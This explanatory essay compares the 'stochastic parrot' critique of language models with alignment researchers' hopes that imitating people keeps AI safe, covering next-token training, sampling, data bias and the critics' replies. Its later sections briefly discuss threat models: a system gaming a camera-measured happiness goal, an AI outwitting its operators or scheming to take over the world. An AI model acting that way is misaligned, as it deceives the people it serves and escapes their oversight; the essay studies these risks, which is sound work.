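# Stochastic parrots and human imitators: two readings of language models compared

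## What does it mean to say that a language model imitates?

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people wrote most of the text those models learned from. Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from that fact. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gave the name "stochastic parrot" to a system that joins word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. Other researchers, who were concerned with the safety of advanced AI, described the same models as imitators of the people who wrote the text. Some of them hoped that an imitator would stay close to human ability.

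Bender and Gebru's paper belongs to AI ethics, which studies the social harms of deployed systems, such as discrimination and lack of accountability. A typical problem is that automatic filters meant to remove hate speech from training text can also remove harmless writing in African American English (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including very capable future ones, do what people intend. A typical problem there is a system that competently pursues something its developers did not want. The two fields overlap in practice. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues class fairness, honesty and the refusal of dangerous requests all as "alignment".

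### Predicting the next token

A token, the unit of text that a language model predicts, is a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes text that often totals trillions of tokens, including web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and computer code. At each position, it uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of them. It should put almost all the probability on one token after "The capital of France is", but spread it over many after "The story begins with".

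The training procedure then looks up the token that the writer actually used and penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to that token. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, defines over the whole training text. For a single passage it comes to

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\log p_\theta(x_1) + \log p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})\right]$$

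Here *x*₁ is the first token of the passage, *x*₂ the second, and so on up to the last, number *T*; *p* is the probability the model gave a token based on the tokens before it, and *θ* is the billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. The loss for the whole training text is the average over its passages. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts *θ* gradually to lower the loss.

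No term in the formula refers to the world. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the training text, and Aboulalaâ warns against taking it as a sign that the continuation is correct.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) explains that if a model could represent any probabilities, the loss would be lowest when its probabilities equalled the frequencies in the training text. If 70% of the occurrences of a phrase continue one way, the best prediction for that continuation is 70%. For short phrases, one could find these frequencies by counting. Claude Shannon did something like this in 1948 with look-up tables of letter sequences, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the approach back further, to Andrey Markov. But counting fails for longer passages, because a string of twenty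 or more tokens seldom occurs twice, and a table has no entry for a string that never occurred. A neural network avoids this problem by treating similar contexts similarly, so it can apply what it learned from one passage to another.

Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, a family of open research models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, with the frequencies in their public training text. On a sample balanced by the length and frequency of the strings, the match was almost perfect for about 20% of inputs. Agreement generally rose with size and training, but predictions still differed considerably from the text on a long tail of inputs, and the models had particular trouble with frequent strings that people continue in many different ways. These models are small by current standards, but the results suggest that pretraining only partly achieves its goal of reproducing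 the statistics of the training text.

### Sampling and taking the likeliest answer

A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and a separate step chooses a token from the list. One method is sampling, in which a token with a probability of 0.45 is chosen 45% of the time. The other is greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token.

If a continuation is right in 45% of such contexts, Aboulalaâ argues, then writing it 45% of the time represents the text faithfully, while always writing it, as greedy decoding would, over-represents it. Greedy decoding also tends to produce flat prose and repetitive loops. A setting called temperature allows for choices between these two methods. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and values near 0 approach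 greedy decoding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set 1.0 as the default for programmers who use their models, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports 0.6 for its web interface. Deployed systems usually also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing one.

An experiment in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used language models to stand in for survey respondents. At low temperatures, the models' answers to several questions had hardly any of the variety that real respondents show. Higher temperatures restored much of the variety but also produced more invalid answers.

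### Pretraining as imitation learning

Imitation learning was developed largely for robots and self-driving cars. A demonstrator, such as a human driver, performs a task many times. The system receives a record of the situations and the driver's actions, and learns to do what the driver would do in each situation. It is not rewarded for reaching the destination. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the system just learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation.

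Pretraining fits this description closely. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) describe next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only consequence of the action is that the text grows by one token. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) makes the same connection for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss given above.

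Cloned drivers and language models also share a fault, which is that early errors can lead to later ones. A cloned driver that strays a little from its lane reaches situations missing from the human driving data, steers worse there, and may drift off the road. A language model is pretrained only on continuing text from the training set, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of an answer. Some researchers have suspected that this is a fundamental limit. Rohatgi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that errors can grow with the length of the text if the model isn't flexible enough to represent the distribution it is learning, but need not compound if it is.

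The analogy with learning to drive from recordings of a human driver is looser in other respects. Engineers normally choose a demonstrator who is good at the task, but nobody chose the people who wrote the web's text for their skill. A recording of a drive also contains most of the information the driver used, whereas a text does not contain most of what its writer used. For example, a restaurant reviewer ate the meal, and the model has only the review. A language model therefore learns to continue a text as people continued similar texts, which is a narrower task than doing what a human would do in the same situation.

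### The text, the writers and the process

To say that a model imitates leaves open what it imitates, and much of the disagreement over language models turns on this.

It may imitate the text, reproducing which words follow which and how often. Shannon's tables do this and nothing more.

A language model may imitate the people who wrote its training text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes writing as a process in which a person with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, then produces an utterance. Only the utterance reaches the training set. But a document usually has one author whose beliefs stay the same throughout, so a model that can infer the author from the opening will predict the rest better.

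Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no indication of who wrote each one. The articles it generated split among the three types in nearly the same proportions (31%, 33% and 36%). A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the output agreed with that type's beliefs. The network as a whole did not represent one consistent set of beliefs, but he could make it write like someone who had one. This was a toy experiment, and Andreas says that real models infer their authors much less cleanly.

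Finally, a model may imitate the process that produced the text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. They argue that predicting how the solution continues requires the method of long multiplication. A model could have memorized any one product, so the argument works only for a range of problems too large for a training set to contain. How a model handles a new problem depends on what it imitates. If nobody had ever written down 347 × 28, a table of past text would have no entry for it, a faithful imitator of schoolchildren would get it wrong about as often as they do, and a system that had learned long multiplication would return 9,716.

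The training loss does not distinguish between the two readings. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the training text receive the same loss, however they compute those probabilities, and their predictions differ only on text unlike anything in the training set.

### Ten writers and one question

An invented example shows how one model can fit opposite descriptions. Suppose ten people answer the same question. Seven repeat a common error, and three experts give the right answer. Suppose also that each answer is a single token and that this 7-to-3 split holds throughout the training text.

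A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 per answer. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 99% it would be 1.39, because the model would give the three experts' answer a probability of only 1%. A perfect predictor therefore gives the wrong answer 70%. This probability estimates how often people write the error, not how confident the model is that the error is true. Sampling from this model produces wrong and right answers in the same proportions as the ten writers. Always taking the most likely answer raises the share of wrong answers from 70% to 100%.

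Now add a cue. Suppose that 80% of the experts use a certain technical phrase before they answer, and only 10% of the other writers do. When the phrase stands in the text, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an expert is writing:

$$P(\text{expert}\mid\text{cue})=\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.1}=\frac{0.24}{0.31}\approx 77\%$$

The phrase raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to about 77%, with no change to the model. Its absence is also informative and lowers the probability to about 9%.

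| Text before the answer | Right answer when sampling | At temperature 0.5 | Taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| The question, then the expert phrase | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| A passage where the phrase could have come and did not | 9% | 1% | 0% |

When given the bare question, this model's most likely answer copies a popular mistake and even exaggerates it, but when the prompt is written in the experts' manner, the model imitates an expert well. Both results come from the same probabilities. The experts' phrase need not have anything to do with whether the answer is true. It works because style and accuracy went together in the training text, and it would stop working if the other seven writers used it as often as the experts.

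Andreas gives an informal example from a 2022 GPT-3 model. When the prompt described a character called Pat as a physicist, the model generated text in which Pat predicted that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the ball to land first, and the generated text included a note that this was incorrect.

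*Transcendence* (2024) compares low-temperature sampling, which favors the most likely answer, to a majority vote among the people imitated. Such a vote can be more accurate than any individual voter when the voters' mistakes differ and cancel out. The vote fails with the ten writers because seven of them make the same mistake.

### After pretraining

Few people use a model straight from pretraining, because developers usually first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. This is still imitation and uses the same loss as pretraining, but the developer now picks the demonstrators, some of which are other language models.

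Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a model for outputs that score well, whether or not a person would have written them. With human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. According to Aboulalaâ, in the ideal outcome the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* the strength of the penalty.

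Once rewards adjust a model's probabilities, they no longer estimate what people write. In the ten-writer case, if the right answer gets a reward of +1 and the wrong one −1, with *β* at 1, the right answer rises from 30% to about 76% without any expert phrase in the prompt. If the people who compare answers share the common error, the rewards are reversed and the wrong answer rises from 70% to about 95%. For mathematics and code, developers can replace human judgement with a program that checks the result, so an answer gets no reward just because seven writers agree on it.

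They are not free of it either, because the old probability is still a factor in the formula, so an answer whose probability started at zero stays at zero. How much of the imitation remains is an open question. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, hold that later training mostly refines one character, the "Assistant", out of the many that pretraining taught the model to simulate. In its summary of this *persona selection model*, Anthropic is less sure that the account is complete, because longer training of this kind might also give a model goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text.

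## What did the 2021 paper claim when it called models stochastic parrots?

The "stochastic parrot" argument concerns language models after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. Its main premise comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) adopted this conclusion and connected it to the people who write the web's text and the people who read what models produce.

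### Form without meaning

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. By meaning they mean a relation between a form and something outside language, which they write as

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* contains expressions and *I* contains communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. For example, a person who says "Open the window!" wants someone to open a real window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Listeners can do this partly because an expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it.

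Training text contains many expressions (*E*) but none of the communicative intents (*I*) behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn the relation between the two from such text, however much of it there is. They argue from principle, so their conclusion applies to any system trained only to predict strings.

They illustrate it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

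The octopus handles small talk well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and the octopus fails to help. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

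Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not learn to give useful advice from even a very long record, because people constantly think of new things to say and it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument works against a system that stores its replies one by one. It is less convincing against a system that learns the process behind the text, as a model that had learned long multiplication could answer problems nobody had written down. In an appendix, they apply the argument to arithmetic and suggest that even completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model. A model that adds correctly refutes that prediction but not their definition of meaning, which can't be tested in the same way.

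Another of their examples shows the limits of the argument more precisely. Bender and Koller hold that if a model learned from all the Java code on GitHub but never saw a program run, it could not work out what a program does, because the text of the code doesn't contain that information. Colleagues objected that GitHub also holds unit tests, short pieces of code that specify which output a program should give for which input. Bender and Koller concede that a model equipped to interpret those tests could learn some of what Java means. They call this partial grounding, a link between form and something beyond it, and they concede something similar about text paired with photographs. By that standard, a chatbot whose developers rewarded it for writing code that passed automatic checks has had some training that the argument does not cover.

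### The parrot and its readers

Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, according to how likely the forms are to combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". In an interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explained the two words. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, and the term is included because the output is not a verbatim copy. A model can therefore produce a sentence nobody has written before without contradicting the description. "Parrot" comes less from the bird, which undoubtedly has an inner life of some kind, than from the verb "to parrot", which means to repeat without understanding.

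Bender and colleagues also argue that readers supply the coherence they find in machine text, which the paper therefore calls "seemingly coherent". Older language models predicted each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer. The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, takes in much longer stretches of text and can stay on topic for paragraphs. As an example, the paper reprints GPT-3's answer to a question about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The answer is a smooth biography with a birth year, a seat in parliament and a series of military commands. People in conversation share common ground, know that they share it, and keep guessing at each other's beliefs and intentions. Readers do the same with an absent author, and form a partial picture of whoever wrote the words. They also do this with machine text, although on this account it has no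 author with beliefs or intentions.

Bender and colleagues write that a language model's text has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a fair reason to doubt that a language model intends to tell anyone anything, but a poor reason to deny that it represents the world or other people, which depends on what is inside the network. Andreas's small network, for example, learned only from articles without author labels, yet its internal state revealed which type of author was writing.

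This part of the argument was also partly a forecast. In the interview, Bender recalls that the authors thought they were "on thin ice" with it, because in late 2020 language models mostly served as components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for instance, a language model ranked the possible word sequences, but the information came from the person speaking. Chatbots have since brought machine-generated text to a very large public, and they have also had training beyond text prediction. For that reason, The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a magazine article, objects to using the label for today's systems. The authors' definition supports the objection, since it covers systems that learn to predict strings. Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors, has since made a similar distinction between language models and the AI systems that companies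 build around them.

### From society to output

A system without access to meaning could still be harmless, but Bender and colleagues argue that it would do damage because of its training text. The amount of training text grew from 16 gigabytes for Google's BERT in 2019 to 745 gigabytes for Google's Switch-C in 2021. They argue that even this much text does not represent people in general.

Internet users are disproportionately young and from developed countries. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links on Reddit, and a 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. These figures are indirect evidence, because they describe the people who shared links and not the people who wrote the linked pages. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment further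 narrows the group of people who write online. An ethnographic study of Twitter documented cases in which the company suspended people who had received death threats but left the senders' accounts up.

Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, more easily find sites that many other sites link to. Bender and colleagues mention older people who blog about age discrimination. A crawler is likely to miss their blogs because few other sites link to them.

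Developers then filter the crawled pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep pages that resembled GPT-2's training text, so the preferences of Reddit's users carried over to the next model. Nobody measured what else the classifier removed. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web text that Google used for Switch-C, discarded every page containing any of about 400 words on a public list of "bad" words. Most of these words relate to sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. But the list also includes "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, so the filter removes pages that LGBTQ people wrote for each other along with pornography and some hate speech.

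Training text also goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote or revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained before these changes keeps the older account. Bender and colleagues called this risk "value-lock". They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Movements that the press ignores may never appear in the training text.

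The paper's most direct evidence concerns the resulting bias in the models. Researchers had found that BERT linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. Models like GPT-3 could generate toxic sentences even from harmless prompts. GPT-2's training text included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Bender and colleagues expect models to amplify such biases as well as repeat them. The ten-writer example shows one way this can happen, since always choosing the most likely answer turned a 70% majority into 100%.

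"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also makes a stronger claim, that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the general population. It bases this on who writes the text and what the filters keep, and cites no count of the views themselves. The inference is plausible for some views and uncertain for others, since a filter that removes pages with racial slurs also removes some racist pages.

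### The harms, and what they depend on

The paper first discusses environmental harm. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure included neural architecture search, in which software tries many network designs, so the figure is not typical of a single training run. Training BERT without such a search was estimated to use about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also ask who is harmed. Rising seas threaten people in the Maldives, but nobody was building comparable models for their language, Dhivehi.

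Most of the other harms begin when people read a model's text. Readers may encounter stereotypes about themselves, or pick up stereotypes about others and then discriminate against them. A model may also produce openly abusive text, which later models may train on. Extremists could fill recruitment forums with generated posts to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people. McGuffie and Newhouse had already shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist.

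Machine translation can do harm when a fluent translation hides an error. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bias also matters in systems that classify text or expand search queries, where the people affected may never see any output. An attacker can also extract personal information that a model has memorized.

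Several of these harms, including energy use and the leak of personal data, would occur whether or not a model had access to meaning. Bender and colleagues treat the leaks separately, as a risk that does not depend on the text seeming coherent. A biased classifier makes biased decisions whether or not it understands the text. Stereotypes and abuse require only a writer who repeats them and a reader who takes them in, and people who understand language produce plenty of both. A model that understood its targets might even be better at recruiting extremists.

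A lack of understanding only partly explains the mistranslation. A translator who understood that the man was greeting people would not have made that mistake. But the police acted on an error they could not see, and a translator who knows both languages well can also make such an error.

The objection about wasted research depends much more directly on the claim that language models can't learn meaning from text. Bender and colleagues argue that the field was putting its effort into getting models to pass tests of understanding that they could pass by exploiting superficial cues. Bender and Koller report that BERT's score on one test of argument comprehension fell to chance when researchers changed the data so that the presence of certain words no longer gave the answer away. If a model could learn meaning from text, work on larger language models would have been a reasonable route to understanding,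 even if that test was a bad one.

Bender and colleagues write that the risks of machine text are deeply connected to the fact that it can enter a conversation without any person or organization being accountable for it, and they call for particular caution with applications that mimic humans. For the harms of machine text in general, this premise matters more than the claim that models don't understand language. A company could accept or avoid responsibility for a system's text whether or not the system understood it.

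### The first critics

The paper was famous before it was published. Sánchez García and Gasser write in *Stochastic Parrots* that it was submitted in October 2020, when Gebru and Mitchell worked at Google. Gebru left the company that December, and accounts differ on whether she resigned or Google dismissed her. Bender, Costello and colleagues cite press reports that Google fired both women because it was alarmed by the paper.

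In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (January 2021), Goldberg endorsed most of the original paper and recommended reading it. His main objection was to the question in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" He argued that small models can also be biased, opaque and wasteful, so a debate about size could persuade people that small models are safe. He is right that the parrot claim applies equally to small models. But he also wrote that none of the paper's criticisms were about model size, which is too strong, because the paper cites a finding that larger models leak more personal information than smaller ones. Gebru replied that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper had shown only that a large amount of data does not guarantee quality. In his view, a large, well-chosen collection would be no worse than a small one. The paper's practical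 answer is that developers should collect only as much data as they can document.

Goldberg also objected that the paper treated as settled the political question of whether a model should reflect its data or the world as its makers think it ought to be. A filter for abusive posts has to recognize slurs, and historians may want a model that keeps the prejudices of the period they study. He would often prefer to deal with offensive output in the application that uses the model.

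Part of this objection overlooks what the paper says. Bender and colleagues criticize the 400-word list partly because it removes writing in which people reclaim slurs, so they are not asking for a model that has never seen one. They also state that any attempt to turn changing norms about sexual harassment into an algorithm is "necessarily political". But they don't make the case for reproducing a biased text faithfully, which some people, such as Goldberg's historians, would want a model to do.

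In March 2021, a commenter on Goldberg's post objected that Goldberg was treating text scraped from the web as if it were an accurate picture of the world. Goldberg replied in April that he had never claimed the data reflect the world. He wanted models to be able to reflect their data, and he thought current ones probably failed even at that, because they over-represented common events and under-represented rare ones. The commenter responded that GPT-3 linked Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of some two billion Muslims are not violent. He or she asked who would want such a model apart from people studying or imitating the prejudices of Reddit's users.

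Lissack (2021), in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, was much harsher. A philosopher of science who considered Gebru's departure from Google appropriate, he argued that *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* presented advocacy as research. He listed twelve assumptions that he thought it should have stated, among them that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst-off. He also complained that it listed harms and ignored benefits. He associated the Dutch word in his title with the case of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented his data. The comparison is unfair, since a paper can be one-sided without inventing anything.

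Lissack worked from a preprint of December 2020, and some of his complaints do not fit the published version. He found no discussion of more efficient models or hardware, but Bender and colleagues cite a workshop on efficient methods and several tools for measuring energy use. They also discuss a benefit, better automatic captions for deaf people, and ask whether it requires larger language models. His charge that they never weigh benefits against costs is stronger. They urge other researchers to do so but don't attempt it themselves, and readers still cannot tell how large a benefit would justify a given amount of energy. He also has a point about labels. Bender and Koller call their work a position paper in its abstract, whereas Bender and colleagues call the 2021 paper a critical overview.

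Neither critic disputed that language models were parrots. Goldberg wrote that smaller models are stochastic parrots too, and Lissack warned against passing off GPT-3's paragraphs as coherent thought.

### Seven claims under one label

Later disputes have mostly been about that very claim, and they are hard to follow because people use the label to say different things. A taxonomy from 2026 separates seven of them. Some appear in the paper and others do not:

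| Claim about language models | Is it in the text of 2021? |
|---|---|
| They are only tables of which word follows which, on a larger scale | The definition sounds like it, but the authors distinguish Transformers from such tables |
| They lack the internal operations that make up reasoning | Partly: the authors deny understanding and say little about reasoning |
| Their competence is a surface effect of training and breaks down on unfamiliar input | Yes, in the passages on superficial cues |
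| They cannot revise their beliefs after training | Only as a worry about outdated social views |
| They cannot be answerable for what they say | Yes, and much of the case about harm rests on it |
| They have no goals of their own | Partly: the authors deny that models have communicative intent |
| They lack consciousness or a soul | No |

The taxonomy attributes three of these claims to the paper: those about reasoning, surface effects and answerability. The last two fit the paper well, but the claim about reasoning fits less well because Bender and colleagues were concerned with whether a model connects words to meanings. A system might carry out a valid deduction on symbols without making that connection.

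The taxonomy also treats the definition as a description of word-frequency tables, and "haphazardly stitching together" does suggest one. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses Transformers' ability to handle long passages to explain why people find the output coherent, so its authors cannot have thought that tables and Transformers worked equally well. Evidence that Transformers are more than tables therefore counts against the definition's wording but not against most of the paper's argument.

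Bender's later explanation of the phrase is broader than the 2021 paper. She said in the interview that some people take "stochastic parrot" to mean that a model has no inner life, and that this is both true and what the authors meant. The paper denies that models have intentions or understand language, but it doesn't discuss inner life. A critic can dispute its claims without taking a view on consciousness.

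The seven claims don't treat grounding separately, although the octopus story is mainly about it. A system could reason soundly, revise its beliefs and pursue goals, and by Bender and Koller's definition still not know what "coconut" refers to.

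## Why did some alignment researchers see safety in a model that imitates people?

Some alignment researchers were interested in systems that imitate people because they worried about what would happen if a system were instead given a goal and left to find the best way to reach it. The best way may be one that no decent person would choose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that always picks the action it predicts will make the most people look happy on a set of cameras. It could easily pick an action that makes people look happy when they aren't. A system that copied a decent person would not do this, because the person wouldn't.

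This argument is older than ChatGPT and was originally about systems that would learn from one person or a small group the developers trusted. Researchers later applied it to models trained on the web, where some of its assumptions are much harder to defend.

### Christiano's copycat

Around 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a series of essays on imitation. In *Against mimicry* he describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would, and nobody has to list in advance everything it must avoid.

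Christiano thought some obvious objections had answers. A person is never in a machine's situation, but someone can operate the machine by remote control, so that the recorded decisions have the same format as the machine's own. The person may be bad at the task, as people often are when they steer robots by hand. In that case, he suggested, one AI system could handle the basic movements for the person, and a second could learn to imitate the person and the first system working together.

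He still concluded the idea was seriously flawed, because most realistic systems cannot copy a person exactly. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

If the robot always fails, it does the same thing as the person 5% of the time. If it stacks the blocks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the rest, the two match only when both happen to fail, which is 0.25% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, also favors failure. Measured from the robot to the person, it is

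$$\log\frac{1}{0.05}\approx 3.0$$

for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that ever stacks slowly, since the person never does. Christiano adds that constant failure makes the robot as hard as possible to tell from the person. That is true but less damaging, because slow stacking does equally well on this measure. A judge who saw one trial, with an even chance of either performer, could identify the performer 97.5% of the time in both cases.

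The trainers wanted the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. A robot that keeps knocking over blocks is useless rather than dangerous, but the example also undermines the safety guarantee. A system that can't do what the person does has to do something else, which depends on how its training handles the mismatch.

Christiano thought it sensible to fall back on optimization, for example by having a rater score how well the system reproduces the intended behavior. But he also wanted to avoid its problems, so in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* he tried to repair imitation. A person, Hugh, performs a task while trying to pass for the machine, Arthur. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and another AI system, Eva, guesses which of them produced each result. In the blocks example, this would give Hugh a reason to slow down. Arthur can learn a task only if both of them can do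 it in a way that Eva can't tell apart. This is a strict limit. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur does not learn to move at all. But neither AI system is ever rewarded for its effects on the world, and Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

Christiano's larger concern was that imitation would stop being practical. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), he pointed out that much of machine learning was already imitation, since translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. He expected that such methods might "simply stop working" as systems advanced, and that developers would then replace or supplement them. Developers did later add reinforcement learning to language models, although pretraining still worked.

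### Cohen's house

In 2019 the AI researcher Michael Cohen asked whether imitation alone might be enough. His post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a group of people in a house with a computer. Researchers show them images, videos and audio files and record what they type in response. A learning algorithm then looks for the most probable policy, the rule that connects what the group is shown with what it types. When the policy is good enough, the researchers freeze it and run it. Cohen noted that the people in the house could be happy and earnestly try to follow instructions. He assumed unlimited computing power and acknowledged that a real system would need approximations.

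Cohen wanted to know whether such copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. They could think much faster than people and run in large numbers. A thousand copies at ten times human speed would do ten thousand person-years of work in a year, even if none of them was cleverer than the people in the house.

In the replies, Cohen accepted that an imitator could fail in the way shown by Christiano's block-stacking problem if it had too few examples or predicted badly. But he thought it would learn any human skill it was capable of learning, and that asking it to find better methods of its own amounted to wishing for a safe general AI.

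Another reader argued that dangerous AI would probably arrive before accurate copies of people. Such a copy has to reproduce memories, biases and errors that other systems can ignore, so it should take more data and computing power to build. Cohen answered that a system trying to take over the world would also need a good model of people, including how they would respond to plans it had not yet carried out. The reader granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that a safe copy must also reproduce human values correctly, whereas a dangerous system needs to model little about people beyond the fact that they would oppose it. Christiano raised a similar concern in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, where he wrote that the key problem was that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the goal by other means.

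### The human-level ceiling

The argument from imitation is about ability as well as conduct. According to the argument, a system trained only to imitate people will not become more capable than they are, a limit called the human-level ceiling. Christiano says many researchers concerned with AI safety had ignored imitation because it seemed unable to go beyond human level. But that limit appeals to anyone who fears a system that could outwit its operators.

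In one simplified setting the ceiling is exact. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method of apprenticeship learning, which Christiano discusses, assumes that the value of a performance is a weighted sum of measurable features. In a video game these could be the points scored and the stars collected. If a player's averages on *k* features are *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ, and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are the weights, the average value is

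$$V = w_1\mu_1 + w_2\mu_2 + \dots + w_k\mu_k$$

A learner that matches each of the player's averages gets the same *V* as the player, whatever the weights are. It can't do better than the player, and it copies every quirk the features measure.

For the general case, the argument needs four premises:

| Premise | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system does what its demonstrators would do in the same situation | Faithful copying | A robot that is too slow to copy successful stacking copies only the failures |
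| The demonstrators have ordinary human abilities and would not cause a catastrophe | A well-chosen demonstrator | The demonstrator means harm, or has powerful AI assistance |
| The system meets situations like those in its training records | Familiar situations | The system gains powers that none of its demonstrators had |
| Nothing after the copying rewards the system for results | No further optimization | Developers add reinforcement learning |

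If all four hold, the system can do nothing that its demonstrators couldn't do, and does nothing that they wouldn't do.

Christiano was willing to give up the idea that an imitator can be no more capable than a human. He thought that if the demonstrator had help from AI systems, and the next system learned to imitate this assisted person, the result could go far beyond human abilities. He hoped the system would still act as a person would, since a person would still be deciding what to do. Cohen kept the limit on ability for each copy but not for the copies together, since his plan relied on their speed and numbers to achieve what the people they imitated could not have done themselves.

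The need for familiar situations is also a problem for his plan, because the people in the house would never have policed the world and their records could not show how they would behave if they did. Commenters pointed out that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* also questioned whether a system would copy people faithfully, since it might learn to plan from them without learning the limits they place on their plans.

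### From chosen people to everyone online

By 2023, developers had trained very capable models on human writing for reasons unrelated to this argument. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and his co-authors asked whether people could safely use such a model if it was purely a predictor.

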